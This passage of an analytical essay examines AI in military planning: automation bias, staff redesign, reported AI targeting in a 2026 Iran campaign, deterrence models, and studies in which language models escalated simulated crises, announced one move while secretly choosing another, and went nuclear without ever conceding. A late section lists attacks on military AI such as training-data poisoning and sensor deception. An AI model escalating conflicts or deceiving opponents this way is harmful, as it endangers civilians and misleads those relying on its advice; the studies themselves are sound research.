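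Some choices may not appear in the log. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political and ethical choices built into a system's design, where the commander cannot see them. A hypothetical planning tool might discard every COA that brings troops within 50 kilometres of a neutral border. The rule might be sensible, and a government might well want it, but a commander who does not know about it will believe that the list is complete. The scoring rule in the COA-GPT experiment valued one friendly unit the same as one enemy unit, which shows how easily a programmer can make such a choice without meaning to.

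There is little evidence on how often any of this happens. Riley argues from principle and Canter from his career. Denzel comes closest to an observation, reporting that some staffs let a coherent recommendation take the place of a decision, but he does not say how many.

### Whether the commander's eye will weaken

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, writing in November 2026, worry more about what years of such habits do to the commander, whose *coup d'oeil* they think needs regular practice. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* similarly warns that handing mental work to AI agents may deprive staff officers of routine chances to exercise judgement.

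The decline would be hard to notice, because an officer's results can improve while the officer's own judgment gets worse. Suppose an officer who would be right 60 percent of the time alone copies software that is right 80 percent of the time. The results improve at once, but if the officer's own accuracy slips to 50 percent over several years, nobody sees it until the network fails or the enemy learns to fool the software. Good results in exercises with the tools on therefore cannot settle the dispute. An army would have to test officers regularly with the tools off and compare them with officers who learned without AI.

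Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's evidence for automation bias includes no such test. They cite research from high-stakes settings in which people accepted 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. That is far above the rates in the aircraft experiments, although the studies probably counted acceptance differently. Even a rate that high would show only that people defer to machines at a given moment. The claim that deference wears away judgement over a career is so far only a prediction.

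AI might also give officers more practice. A brigade commander may fight only a few large exercises in several years, and a simulation could offer hundreds of battles with prompt feedback. The students at Fort Leavenworth reportedly learned from having to argue against Claude's forecast. The effect on officers' skill depends largely on which work the software takes over. Canter divides a staff officer's job into five stages: a requirement arises, someone assigns it, and an officer analyses the problem, writes the paper or briefing, and follows the decision through. Assigning tasks and chasing replies probably teach an officer little about war. Officers exercise their judgement in the analysis, so an army that wanted to protect that skill would automate that stage last.

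The other half of the argument is that shared models narrow the range of thought. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that this "algorithmic monoculture" will leave commanders slower to notice novelty and deception. Suppose that a division has three brigades, and each intelligence officer has a 20 percent chance of falling for an enemy deception. If they judge independently, all three are fooled in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on one model that is fooled 20 percent of the time, they are all fooled in 20 percent of cases. The average number of brigades fooled is 0.6 either way, but with a shared model the errors coincide, so no brigade is left to warn the others. A model that is fooled only 10 percent of the time would halve the average number of mistakes, but all three brigades would still be fooled at once about twelve times as often as with independent officers.

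GenAI.mil now offers three companies' models, and in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez notes that users can get a "first, second and third opinion". This should help somewhat, though the companies train their models on much of the same text, and Byun and Wilder found that language models even share errors with people. In Denzel's experience, the models kept producing balanced plans of the same type by default, but when the planners asked for rival framings, they got ones that failed in different places. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat would also have officers routinely attack each other's reasoning and keep a way to command without the systems. These measures need no new technology but would take time from other training.

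### A smaller headquarters

If software does more of the staff's work, an army can cut the staff. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site, describes the headquarters of a battlegroup, a force built around one battalion, as ten to fifteen people working in tents, rooms or, increasingly, underground. Higher headquarters are far larger and easy to find. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) includes an image of the electronic emissions of a brigade training at Fort Irwin, California, in which the command posts glow bright red. The article also argues that headquarters have grown so large that adding people brings diminishing returns and severe coordination problems.

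Jensen and Strohmeyer consider the present staff model, which they trace to Napoleon, too slow for war against China. Their report, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, sets out three ways to redesign it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the report with support from the Pentagon's AI office. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI systems of the kind the report discusses.

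- In the *Networked Staff*, each section keeps its function but shrinks to a few people working with an AI agent. The intelligence agent passes likely enemy moves straight to the artillery agent, which checks them against the ammunition in stock. Officers review what reaches the commander. The design is fragile if the links between the agents break.
- In the *Relational Staff*, clusters of agents act as competing planning teams. One might plan to defend a piece of ground while another plans to strike first and spoil the enemy's attack, and the commander, with perhaps a few aides, chooses between them or sets one to criticise the other. This design needs the fewest people and depends most on the commander, who must know enough to ask the right questions.
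- In the *Adaptive Staff*, a small staff works with a planning agent that draws on doctrine and history. Other agents compare its plans with supplies, readiness and reports of the enemy, and send corrections back. The commander steers a plan that keeps changing. A wrong report could presumably travel round the same loop.

Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, which scored highest against three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a missile and air bombardment, and a landing). But the researchers got these scores by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate the designs. Experienced officers had helped develop and criticise the options in three workshops, but no staff of any of the three kinds fought a battle. The result would pass Hill and Blair's test, since separately built systems converged on it, but convergence proves little when nobody can check the answer. Jensen and Strohmeyer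 themselves treat the designs as starting points and call for several years of experiments, with annual reports to Congress.

The shift described at the start of this section would go furthest in the Relational Staff. A commander would compare finished plans from competing teams of machines and have few staff officers to ask why the problem was framed as it was. In the Adaptive Staff, officers still shape the question they give the planning agent, which may be the better reason to prefer it.

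All three designs make the headquarters harder to find by cutting spare staff. Suppose a headquarters must cover seven functions, such as intelligence, artillery and supply, and each officer has a 10 percent chance of being sick, asleep or wounded when needed. With three qualified officers for each function, the chance that at least one function has nobody available is under 1 percent. With one officer for each, it is 52 percent (1 − 0.9⁷). Software might cover a gap for an hour, but Jensen and Strohmeyer also expect the officers to take over when networks fail, and seven people cannot do by hand the planning that dozens used to do.

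Spare officers offer little protection against a missile if they all work in the same tent. An army could instead divide the 21 officers into three posts of seven, each able to run the battle. If the enemy has a 20 percent chance of destroying one large headquarters and a 10 percent chance of destroying each small one, the chance of losing all command falls from 20 percent to 0.1 percent, provided the three losses are independent. But the posts would have to stay in contact to cover for one another, and every transmission helps the enemy find them. This arrangement also still requires all 21 officers. Cutting the staff to a single post of seven would make the headquarters harder to find, but no other post could take over if the enemy destroyed it.

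## Whether better plans win wars

A headquarters can be small, fast and well advised and still lose, because the enemy also plans. The argument's fourth premise is that better decisions bring better results. Theorists doubted that premise before its first large wartime test, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

### What a perfect planner could gain

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers a far more capable AI than the argument for planning tools requires. He expects artificial general intelligence to give a country at war real advantages, though smaller ones than people imagine. One reason comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Capable enemies avoid being predictable, and Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence will lose to them a significant part of the time.

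An invented river crossing shows why. A brigade can cross in the north or the south, and the enemy can put its one reserve behind either site. The brigade's chances of success, in percent, are:

| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade crosses in the north | 30 | 90 |
| Brigade crosses in the south | 70 | 10 |

A brigade that always chose the north would soon face the reserve there and succeed 30 percent of the time. Its safest method is to toss a coin, which gives it a 50 percent chance of success wherever the reserve is. The enemy can keep it from doing better by putting the reserve in the north two times out of three, since the brigade then has a 50 percent chance at either site. No planner, human or machine, can beat 50 percent against such an enemy by thinking harder. Knowing where the reserve is would help a great deal, and so would a stronger brigade.

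Better planning can gain more against an enemy with habits. If the enemy put the reserve in the north nine times out of ten, an attacker whose machine detected the pattern would cross in the south and succeed 64 percent of the time. The gain from better planning therefore depends largely on how many mistakes the enemy makes. Weisiger adds that the machine would probably have its own blind spots at first, and that the enemy would look for them.

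His other reason is firepower. Troops who gather for an attack are easier to destroy, while defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. A machine that could simulate all this accurately might find the route with the fewest casualties, but "the cheapest route would still be far from free". If a typical route would result in 400 casualties and the best one in 250, good planning prevents 150 casualties, but a brigade that cannot sustain 250 still cannot attack.

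Weisiger concedes that AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies that do not. He also expects it to make well-supplied defences even harder to break. If so, better planning might help an attacker less than it helps a defender with the same tools.

### The case for speed

Advocates can reply that clever plans do not decide most battles, and that the side that acts sooner and coordinates its forces usually wins with an ordinary plan. The two tank companies in the U.S. Army's example had a reasonable intent to follow and were destroyed because neither supported the other. In the crossing example, a brigade that gets over the river before the reserve can move has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in the north, wherever the reserve started. To achieve that, AI would only need to get the guns, engineers and tanks to an obvious site a few hours earlier.

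Some evidence supports this. Arquilla describes a 2019 war game at Fort Benning in which AI managed all the intelligence and reconnaissance for a small defending force, while officers did the same for a much larger attacking force. The defenders won soundly. But this was a single game, and Weisiger would expect a defensive success.

The Iran war offers a more direct example. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat warnings to cockpits from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft moving at 500 kilometres an hour flies roughly 170 to 250 kilometres in twenty to thirty minutes, but only about 400 metres in three seconds. If the figures are right, this must have made crews safer.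 But it shows that information was passed on faster, and little about whether anyone planned better.

Weisiger doubts that a lead in speed lasts. In Ukraine each side answered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and he expects any system that gives a large advantage to become the enemy's first target. An army would have to keep replacing its best equipment, so factory output would limit what fast decisions could achieve. According to Arquilla, Ukrainian drones now let AI take over the attack when jamming cuts the link to the operator, but Russia will presumably look for a way to counter that too.

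### Stable data and agreed goals

Jon Lindsay, who with Goldfarb divided decisions into prediction and judgement, separately argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Texas National Security Review, 2023) that good data and clear judgement come from institutions, meaning the shared rules, standards and routines that let people cooperate. A ride-sharing company can automate its routes and bills because the maps are standard, the records of earlier trips are plentiful, and the company knows what it wants from a trip. In war, people lie, hide and break rules, and no court stops them.

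Lindsay strengthens this with a standard idea from the theory of war. Fighting harms both sides, so two governments that agreed about who would win, and about how much each cared, would usually prefer a deal. When war breaks out, at least one of them has probably misjudged the other, so wars tend to begin where prediction has already failed.

He also recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for a battle whose conditions the enemy could change on the day, and that nobody could test it realistically beforehand. Programmers normally repair such systems in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

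Lindsay concludes, much as he and Goldfarb had, that AI will do best in supply and administration, the parts of war that most resemble peace. He was scornful about fighting "at machine speed", which he called "just 10 years away, and it always will be". That looks too confident now, since U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day with AI's help. His theory copes with the surprise better than his joke does. Armed forces have kept files on fixed enemy sites for decades, in standard formats, and choosing a weapon for one of them is a routine job. Lindsay borrows eight conditions that favour machine learning from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds all of them complicated in war. Applied to two tasks in the Iran war (the verdicts are not his), they come out very differently:

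| Condition | Striking a known, fixed site | Reopening the Strait of Hormuz |
|---|---|---|
| Defined inputs and outputs | Mostly met: a site goes in, a weapon and aim point come out | Not met: the result depends on ship owners, insurers and Iran's leaders |
| Many past examples | Met | Not met |
| Clear goals and feedback | Mostly met: pictures show the damage | Not met: feedback is slow and disputed |
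| Little need for background knowledge | Met for many sites | Not met |
| No need to explain the decision | Not met: commanders must justify strikes | Not met |
| Tolerance of error | High for an empty bunker, very low near civilians | Low |
| Slow change | Met if the files are current | Not met: Iran adapts |
| No physical skill | Met for choosing the target | Not met: ships need protection |

Lindsay also predicted that an enemy facing an automated force might avoid direct battle, widen the war to places where the machines do not operate, attack civilians, or drag the war out to raise its cost. He feared that militaries using AI would win engagements quickly but make the political conflict longer.

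### What AI did in the Iran campaign

The United States called its part of the joint attack with Israel Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper commanded it as head of U.S. Central Command. In a video on 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said AI tools sifted huge amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Work that had taken hours or days now took seconds, he said, and people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name any system.

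Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a conference held by Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. Stanley said Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated courses of action. Klare reports that with Claude added, commanders could produce target lists by category, rank them by importance, and get new lists within minutes of the damage reports. Air Force Times reports that the system also drafted a legal justification for each strike.

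The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, reports that AI and CIA intelligence helped the two countries plan the opening strike on Iran's leaders and time it for a Saturday morning meeting. The strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

"Course of action" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a brigade staff, because Stanley was describing only how to hit one target, including the direction of attack and the munition. A campaign plan has to address which kinds of target to attack first, how the enemy will respond, and what would count as the end. None of these accounts describes AI helping with those questions, so the campaign tested whether AI could speed up targeting but hardly tested whether it could improve strategy.

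### What the campaign achieved

U.S. forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets, according to the April White House figures that Klare cites. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent since the start of the campaign, according to DefenseScoop. Brennan reports that Cooper later said the force had met its military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

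Officials had also set a harder test. In March, the White House wrote in *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury's Crushing Success* (2026) that the purpose of destroying Iran's navy, missiles and drones was to remove any meaningful threat to shipping in places like the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. By that standard, the campaign had not succeeded eight months later. At the end of October, *Top U.S. Middle East commander briefs Trump on Iran blockade* (2026), an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan, described President Trump as seeking talks while preparing for a possible return to major combat. In late November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking U.S. forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the strait.

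Both sets of facts can be true because Iran was fighting a different war. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Maximilian Bremer, a retired Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center argue that the United States won a war of destruction from high altitude but lost a war of disruption near the surface. Iran only had to scare ships away from the strait, which is 21 miles wide. A drone from the Iranian coast can reach a tanker there in minutes. Iranian attacks had also pushed American carriers and fighters too far back to guard the strait, though they could still bomb Iran. Insurance for the passage effectively collapsed.

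Cooper had said that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the early days. If that was about 400 a day, which is a guess, the 83 percent fall Caine reported would leave about 68 a day. An air force would call this a success, but even one drone is a worry for the owner of a tanker.

Bremer and Grieco blame a plan that treated Iran's drones and missiles as a nuisance. The White House denied this, saying that the military had planned for a closure of the strait for decades. According to Báo Mới's *Tư lệnh CENTCOM*, a Vietnamese summary of a Jerusalem Post analysis, Cooper did not deal with the strait first because his forces had to wear down Iran's drones, missiles and navy beforehand, which would take at least a month. That sequence was reasoned, and it might have worked against an enemy that needed a large force to close the strait.

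The dispute matters for the "injection of genius" argument because extra planning could have fixed only some of the possible faults. If the United States lacked cheap interceptors and aircraft that could stay over the strait for hours, as Bremer and Grieco also say, no planning staff could have supplied them in March. If the fault was the assumption about what Iran would do, the case resembles Gamelin's, and more options would have helped only if somebody had used them to challenge that assumption.

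### Arquilla's verdict

Arquilla goes further and counts the war as another failure of strategic bombing, meaning air attack on an enemy's homeland intended to win without a ground campaign. American bombers flattened North Korean cities, and the Korean War ended in a draw. They dropped more on North Vietnam than the Allies had dropped on Nazi Germany, and the United States lost. The 78-day campaign against Serbia in 1999 contributed to a Serbian withdrawal from Kosovo but did negligible damage to concealed Serbian ground troops. Arquilla writes that Air Force generals told him they hoped AI would finally make such bombing work.

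Arquilla's history is persuasive, but it makes Iran a poor test of AI. If bombing alone nearly always fails, its failure in Iran shows only that AI did not rescue a bad method, not that AI made no difference. *In Iran, air power fails America once again* had already made the same case in April, when Arquilla still thought ground operations might follow within days.

His arithmetic on human control also depends on how many teams reviewed the targets. He puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day, which leaves just under three minutes for each if one team reviews them all in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly an hour for each, and no public source gives the number of teams. The average over all 38 days was also lower, at about 340 a day.

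Arquilla praises the military use of AI in maintenance, supply and reconnaissance, and in drones that support troops in contact. He and Lindsay agree on supply, although they start from different premises.

A legal scholar's reading of the campaign gives advocates of speed more support. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) of his Just Security article, Schmitt argues that air power can still serve strategic ends, but that the United States failed to exploit the tempo and scale of its first strikes and so gave Iran time to recover and adapt. If he is right, speed created an opportunity that commanders or their political superiors did not use. According to the same summary, however, air power will struggle against Iran's strategy, which depends more on a believable threat to ships than on military strength.

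### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from just over 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. O'Connor wrote in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

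Nobody has established whether AI played a part in the strike. In September, Arab News reported that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI. Anonymous sources have given conflicting accounts. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who blamed people. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes. Arquilla writes as if AI's use of old data were the known cause, which goes beyond the public record.

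### Why one campaign cannot settle it

There is no version of this war fought without AI to compare it with. The United States also had stealth aircraft, precise weapons, Israel as a partner and good intelligence on Iran's leaders, and any of these could explain the success of the first days. Iran also chose not to contest what AI was best at. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the project that became Maven, said that Iran had decided at the outset to cede the conventional fight because it knew it would lose.

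A rough calculation shows that the outcome is only weak evidence about whether AI helps. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely. In the first, AI makes no difference, and bombing alone would fail to subdue Iran 90 percent of the time. In the second, AI helps, and bombing alone would fail 80 percent of the time. Seeing the bombing fail should raise this person's confidence in the first view only from 50 to 53 percent (0.9 / 1.7). An Iranian surrender would have been stronger evidence, raising confidence in the second view from 50 to 67 percent (0.2 / 0.3).

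Better records could make up for some of this by letting analysts compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Those records are mostly secret, and some may not exist. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a U.S. military spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. The military also releases little about matters unrelated to AI. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a report of nearly 400 pages on the drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army has not published it, and the copy CBS obtained was heavily redacted.

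A good plan can also serve a bad strategy. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the targeting systems exist to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. A defender of AI planning could accept all of this and argue that the software worked as designed and the politicians were at fault.

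The answer is fair, but if defenders of the premise always blame defeats on strategy and credit victories to AI, no war could be evidence against it. They would have to make a narrower claim that a campaign could refute, such as that AI lets a force hit the same targets with fewer losses, fewer wasted weapons and fewer dead civilians. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces can learn whether their tools are improving such results only if somebody checks the effects after each operation.

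## Whether better planning deters an attack

Better planning might prevent a war if it convinces a government that it would lose by attacking. The Iran campaign hardly tested this half of the fourth premise, because the United States and Israel struck first. Scale AI makes the claim most fully, under the name "deterrence by decision advantage". The company argues that deterrence in the twentieth century rested on the certainty of overwhelming retaliation, and that an adversary would now hold back because it knew U.S. forces could see the battlefield more clearly and change their plans faster. Scale AI has a commercial stake in the claim, including through Thunderforge, a planning system that the U.S. military is testing at its Pacific and European commands.

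Faster planning could plausibly deter an attack. Scale AI says that a plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years, and that even small changes can take months. An attacker might therefore hope to seize an island or a strip of border before the defender has a plan that fits the situation. The attacker would have less reason for that hope if the defender could produce a workable new plan in a day.

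### What the attacker has to believe

A simple model shows how much depends on the attacker's beliefs. Suppose that a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, that it expects to succeed with probability p, and that attacking costs C whether or not it succeeds. It attacks if

pV > C

With V = 100 and C = 40, the attacker needs a chance of success p above 0.4. At p = 0.5 the expected gain is 50, which is more than the cost, so it attacks. At p = 0.35 the expected gain is only 35, so it does not attack.

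Now suppose that AI improves the defender's planning enough to cut the attacker's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.35, but the attacker does not find out. It still estimates its chance at 0.5, so it attacks. The better planning makes the defender more likely to win the war but does not prevent it.

More often, the attacker will have heard of the advantage but be unsure whether it is real. If it thinks the claim is true with probability q, it puts its chance of success at 0.5 − 0.15q, which falls below 0.4 only if q is more than two thirds. An announcement alone is unlikely to make the attacker that confident, because a defender without the advantage could announce the same thing. Scale AI acknowledges that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature. If the army that owns a planning system cannot tell how reliable it is, a foreign general staff has little reason to be two-thirds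 sure that the system gives an advantage.

The model also assumes the attacker loses nothing by waiting. A government that expects to lose 10 by waiting, perhaps because its rival is arming, will attack whenever pV − C is greater than −10. At p = 0.35 the attack is worth −5, so the government attacks even though it fully believes in the defender's advantage. This may partly explain why Iran kept attacking ships after weeks of seeing how fast U.S. forces could strike. It was already at war and had less to lose by fighting on.

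### The cost of showing an advantage

Foreign governments can count a defender's tanks and ships in satellite images, but they cannot see how good its planning is. A defender that wants others to believe in its planning has to demonstrate it, for example by publishing test results or inviting foreign officers to an exercise. Test results may not convince anyone, because a foreign government that reads about the 97 percent score in the U.S. Air Force's experiment can also read the organisers' reasons for caution.

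A demonstration also shows the adversary what to attack. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) lists several ways an enemy could do this: stealing a model's internal numbers, poisoning its training data, blinding or deceiving the sensors that feed it, cutting the links that carry the data, or damaging the data centres. In the example, the defender's planning lowered the attacker's chance of success by 0.15. If the demonstration helps the attacker recover more than 0.05 of that, its chance rises above 0.4 again and it attacks.

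Some weapons lose little of their effectiveness when others know they exist. Every government knows that the United States has missile submarines, and this does not help anyone find them. An army could try to reveal its AI capability in the same way, by letting observers see how quickly a headquarters reacts while hiding the software and data. But observers could not tell from the speed alone whether the software was responsible or the staff had rehearsed the problem.

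An advantage that is still growing creates a different danger. If the attacker's chance of success is 0.45 today and will be 0.35 next year, when the defender's new system is ready, attacking now is worth 5 and attacking next year is not worth it. Scale AI urges the United States to move fast to exploit its lead, and a rival might decide to attack first if it believed the company.

Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) describes a nuclear version of this problem. Submarines and mobile launchers let a country retaliate after a surprise attack because an enemy cannot easily find them. If AI could reliably track them, the country might doubt that they would survive and feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis. Its complete belief in the enemy's advantage would make war more likely.

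### When both sides have AI

The adversary may also have AI. Patrick Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, worries that planners in Beijing or Pyongyang will think a language model can predict what the United States will do. They might then discount American threats and call American bluffs.

Suppose that an invasion succeeds 80 percent of the time if the United States stays out and 20 percent if it intervenes, and that V and C are as before. An attacker who sees a 75 percent chance of intervention estimates its chance of success at 35 percent (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) and never attacks. If the attacker had a program that perfectly predicted the American decision, uncertainty would no longer deter it, and it would attack in the 25 percent of cases in which the United States was going to stay out.

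A program that is wrong but that the attacker trusts could be worse. If it estimated the chance of intervention at 30 percent when the real chance was 75 percent, the attacker would expect a 62 percent chance of success and would attack. It would then have a 75 percent chance of fighting the United States.

The Korean War offers a likely example of such an error. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the U.S. Secretary of State, publicly described an American defence line in the Pacific that left out South Korea. A program given every statement Washington had made until then would probably have predicted that the United States would not fight there. When North Korea invaded in June, President Truman ordered in ground troops within a week. The prediction would have been reasonable on the evidence, but Truman had not yet had to decide whether to fight.

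Cronin accepts that AI might instead give governments an accurate sense of the danger and so strengthen deterrence. He thinks the outcome depends on the data and that nobody knows what it will be. His evidence also comes from early research, which is far from a government choosing war because of a forecast. A December 2023 paper by researchers at a Chinese military university described experiments with commercial language models intended to help outwit opposing forces. A review of open sources found North Korean work on using machine learning to simulate artillery fire.

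Johnson objects to automating Boyd's loop partly because of the lack of nuclear crises to learn from. In an article for CSIS, he argues that nuclear deterrence works partly by keeping the enemy guessing and leaving something to chance. He also fears that software built to pursue one goal could raise false alarms in the unfamiliar conditions of a nuclear crisis and start an unintended escalation.

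Training software on simulated crises adds another problem, because the designer decides how the simulated enemy reacts. If that enemy always backs down, the software will learn to make threats.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated 14 days of interaction among eight fictional countries. In each simulation, the same language model controlled all eight. Each day a country could message the others and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three settings, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither.

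Each action had a severity score, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. All the models escalated at first, even in the neutral setting, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral setting rose from about 10 to 26. Every model also kept building up its armed forces, although disarmament was one of the available actions.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.2 percent of their actions. The rate was about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its explanation for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call the study an illustrative proof of concept, and all five models are long out of date.

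Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, added a comparison with people. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

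This measure of agreement gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 came closest to the experts by that measure, yet it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels. It also fired more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

The researchers also described all the players on some teams as strict pacifists and all those on others as aggressive sociopaths, but this did not significantly change what the simulated teams did. A planner who asked one of these models how a cautious leader and a reckless one would respond to a deterrent threat might have received much the same answer for both.

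### Payne's nuclear tournament

Newer models seem better at telling opponents apart. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers Payne had assigned them on a scale that went up to 1,000. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them more severe than the player intended, and the opponent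 was not told it was an accident.

Whether a scenario had a deadline made a large difference to the results. The results here exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it passed the tactical nuclear threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

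(The last column includes the games against copies.)

The most widely reported figure is 95 percent, but accounts differ on what it measures. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats instead. In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and in 95 percent at least one side passed 450 on the scale, where tactical use begins.

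The second figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because some options above 450 are only threats. A strategic nuclear threat is at 850, for example, and Claude once described choosing it as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2.

In the games, threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 percent of those at the tactical threshold. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks. If they did so only 10 percent of the time, the nuclear actions would have had some effect. The games also began in the middle of a crisis, so they show little about whether a model would have started one. Johnson,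 whom Jacobs quotes, thinks AI may even strengthen deterrence by making threats look more credible.

The games offer some support for Cronin's worry about prediction. In one, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. Just before the deadline, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini had read the record correctly, but GPT-5.2 now faced certain defeat if it waited. Under that condition, the attacker in the simple model is no longer deterred.

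### From role-play to advice

None of this proves that a language model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons, because Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the result. In the simple model, this means C was very low for any player who stopped short of all-out war.

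The briefings also encouraged risk. They described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. Newer versions have replaced the models he tested.

But the rules do not explain everything. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines, although this made it lose, and when it played against itself neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne suspects that its training to avoid harmful answers held it back until a deadline overrode this restraint, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models also learned from scholars of international relations, who write more about how conflicts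 escalate than about how they calm down.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. If the models' training causes it, the tendency will probably carry over to a model that advises a real staff, but if the rules of the games cause it, that model may behave quite differently. Researchers could start to separate the two causes by having people and models play the same game twice, once with Payne's scoring and once with a heavy penalty for civilian deaths.

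Eight of the 30 choices in Payne's study were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, in about 7 percent of choices. This would matter even if a model only drafted options, because a staff that asked for its three best might never see a concession among them. President Kennedy's settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 included one, a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

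### Miscalculation and the nuclear decision

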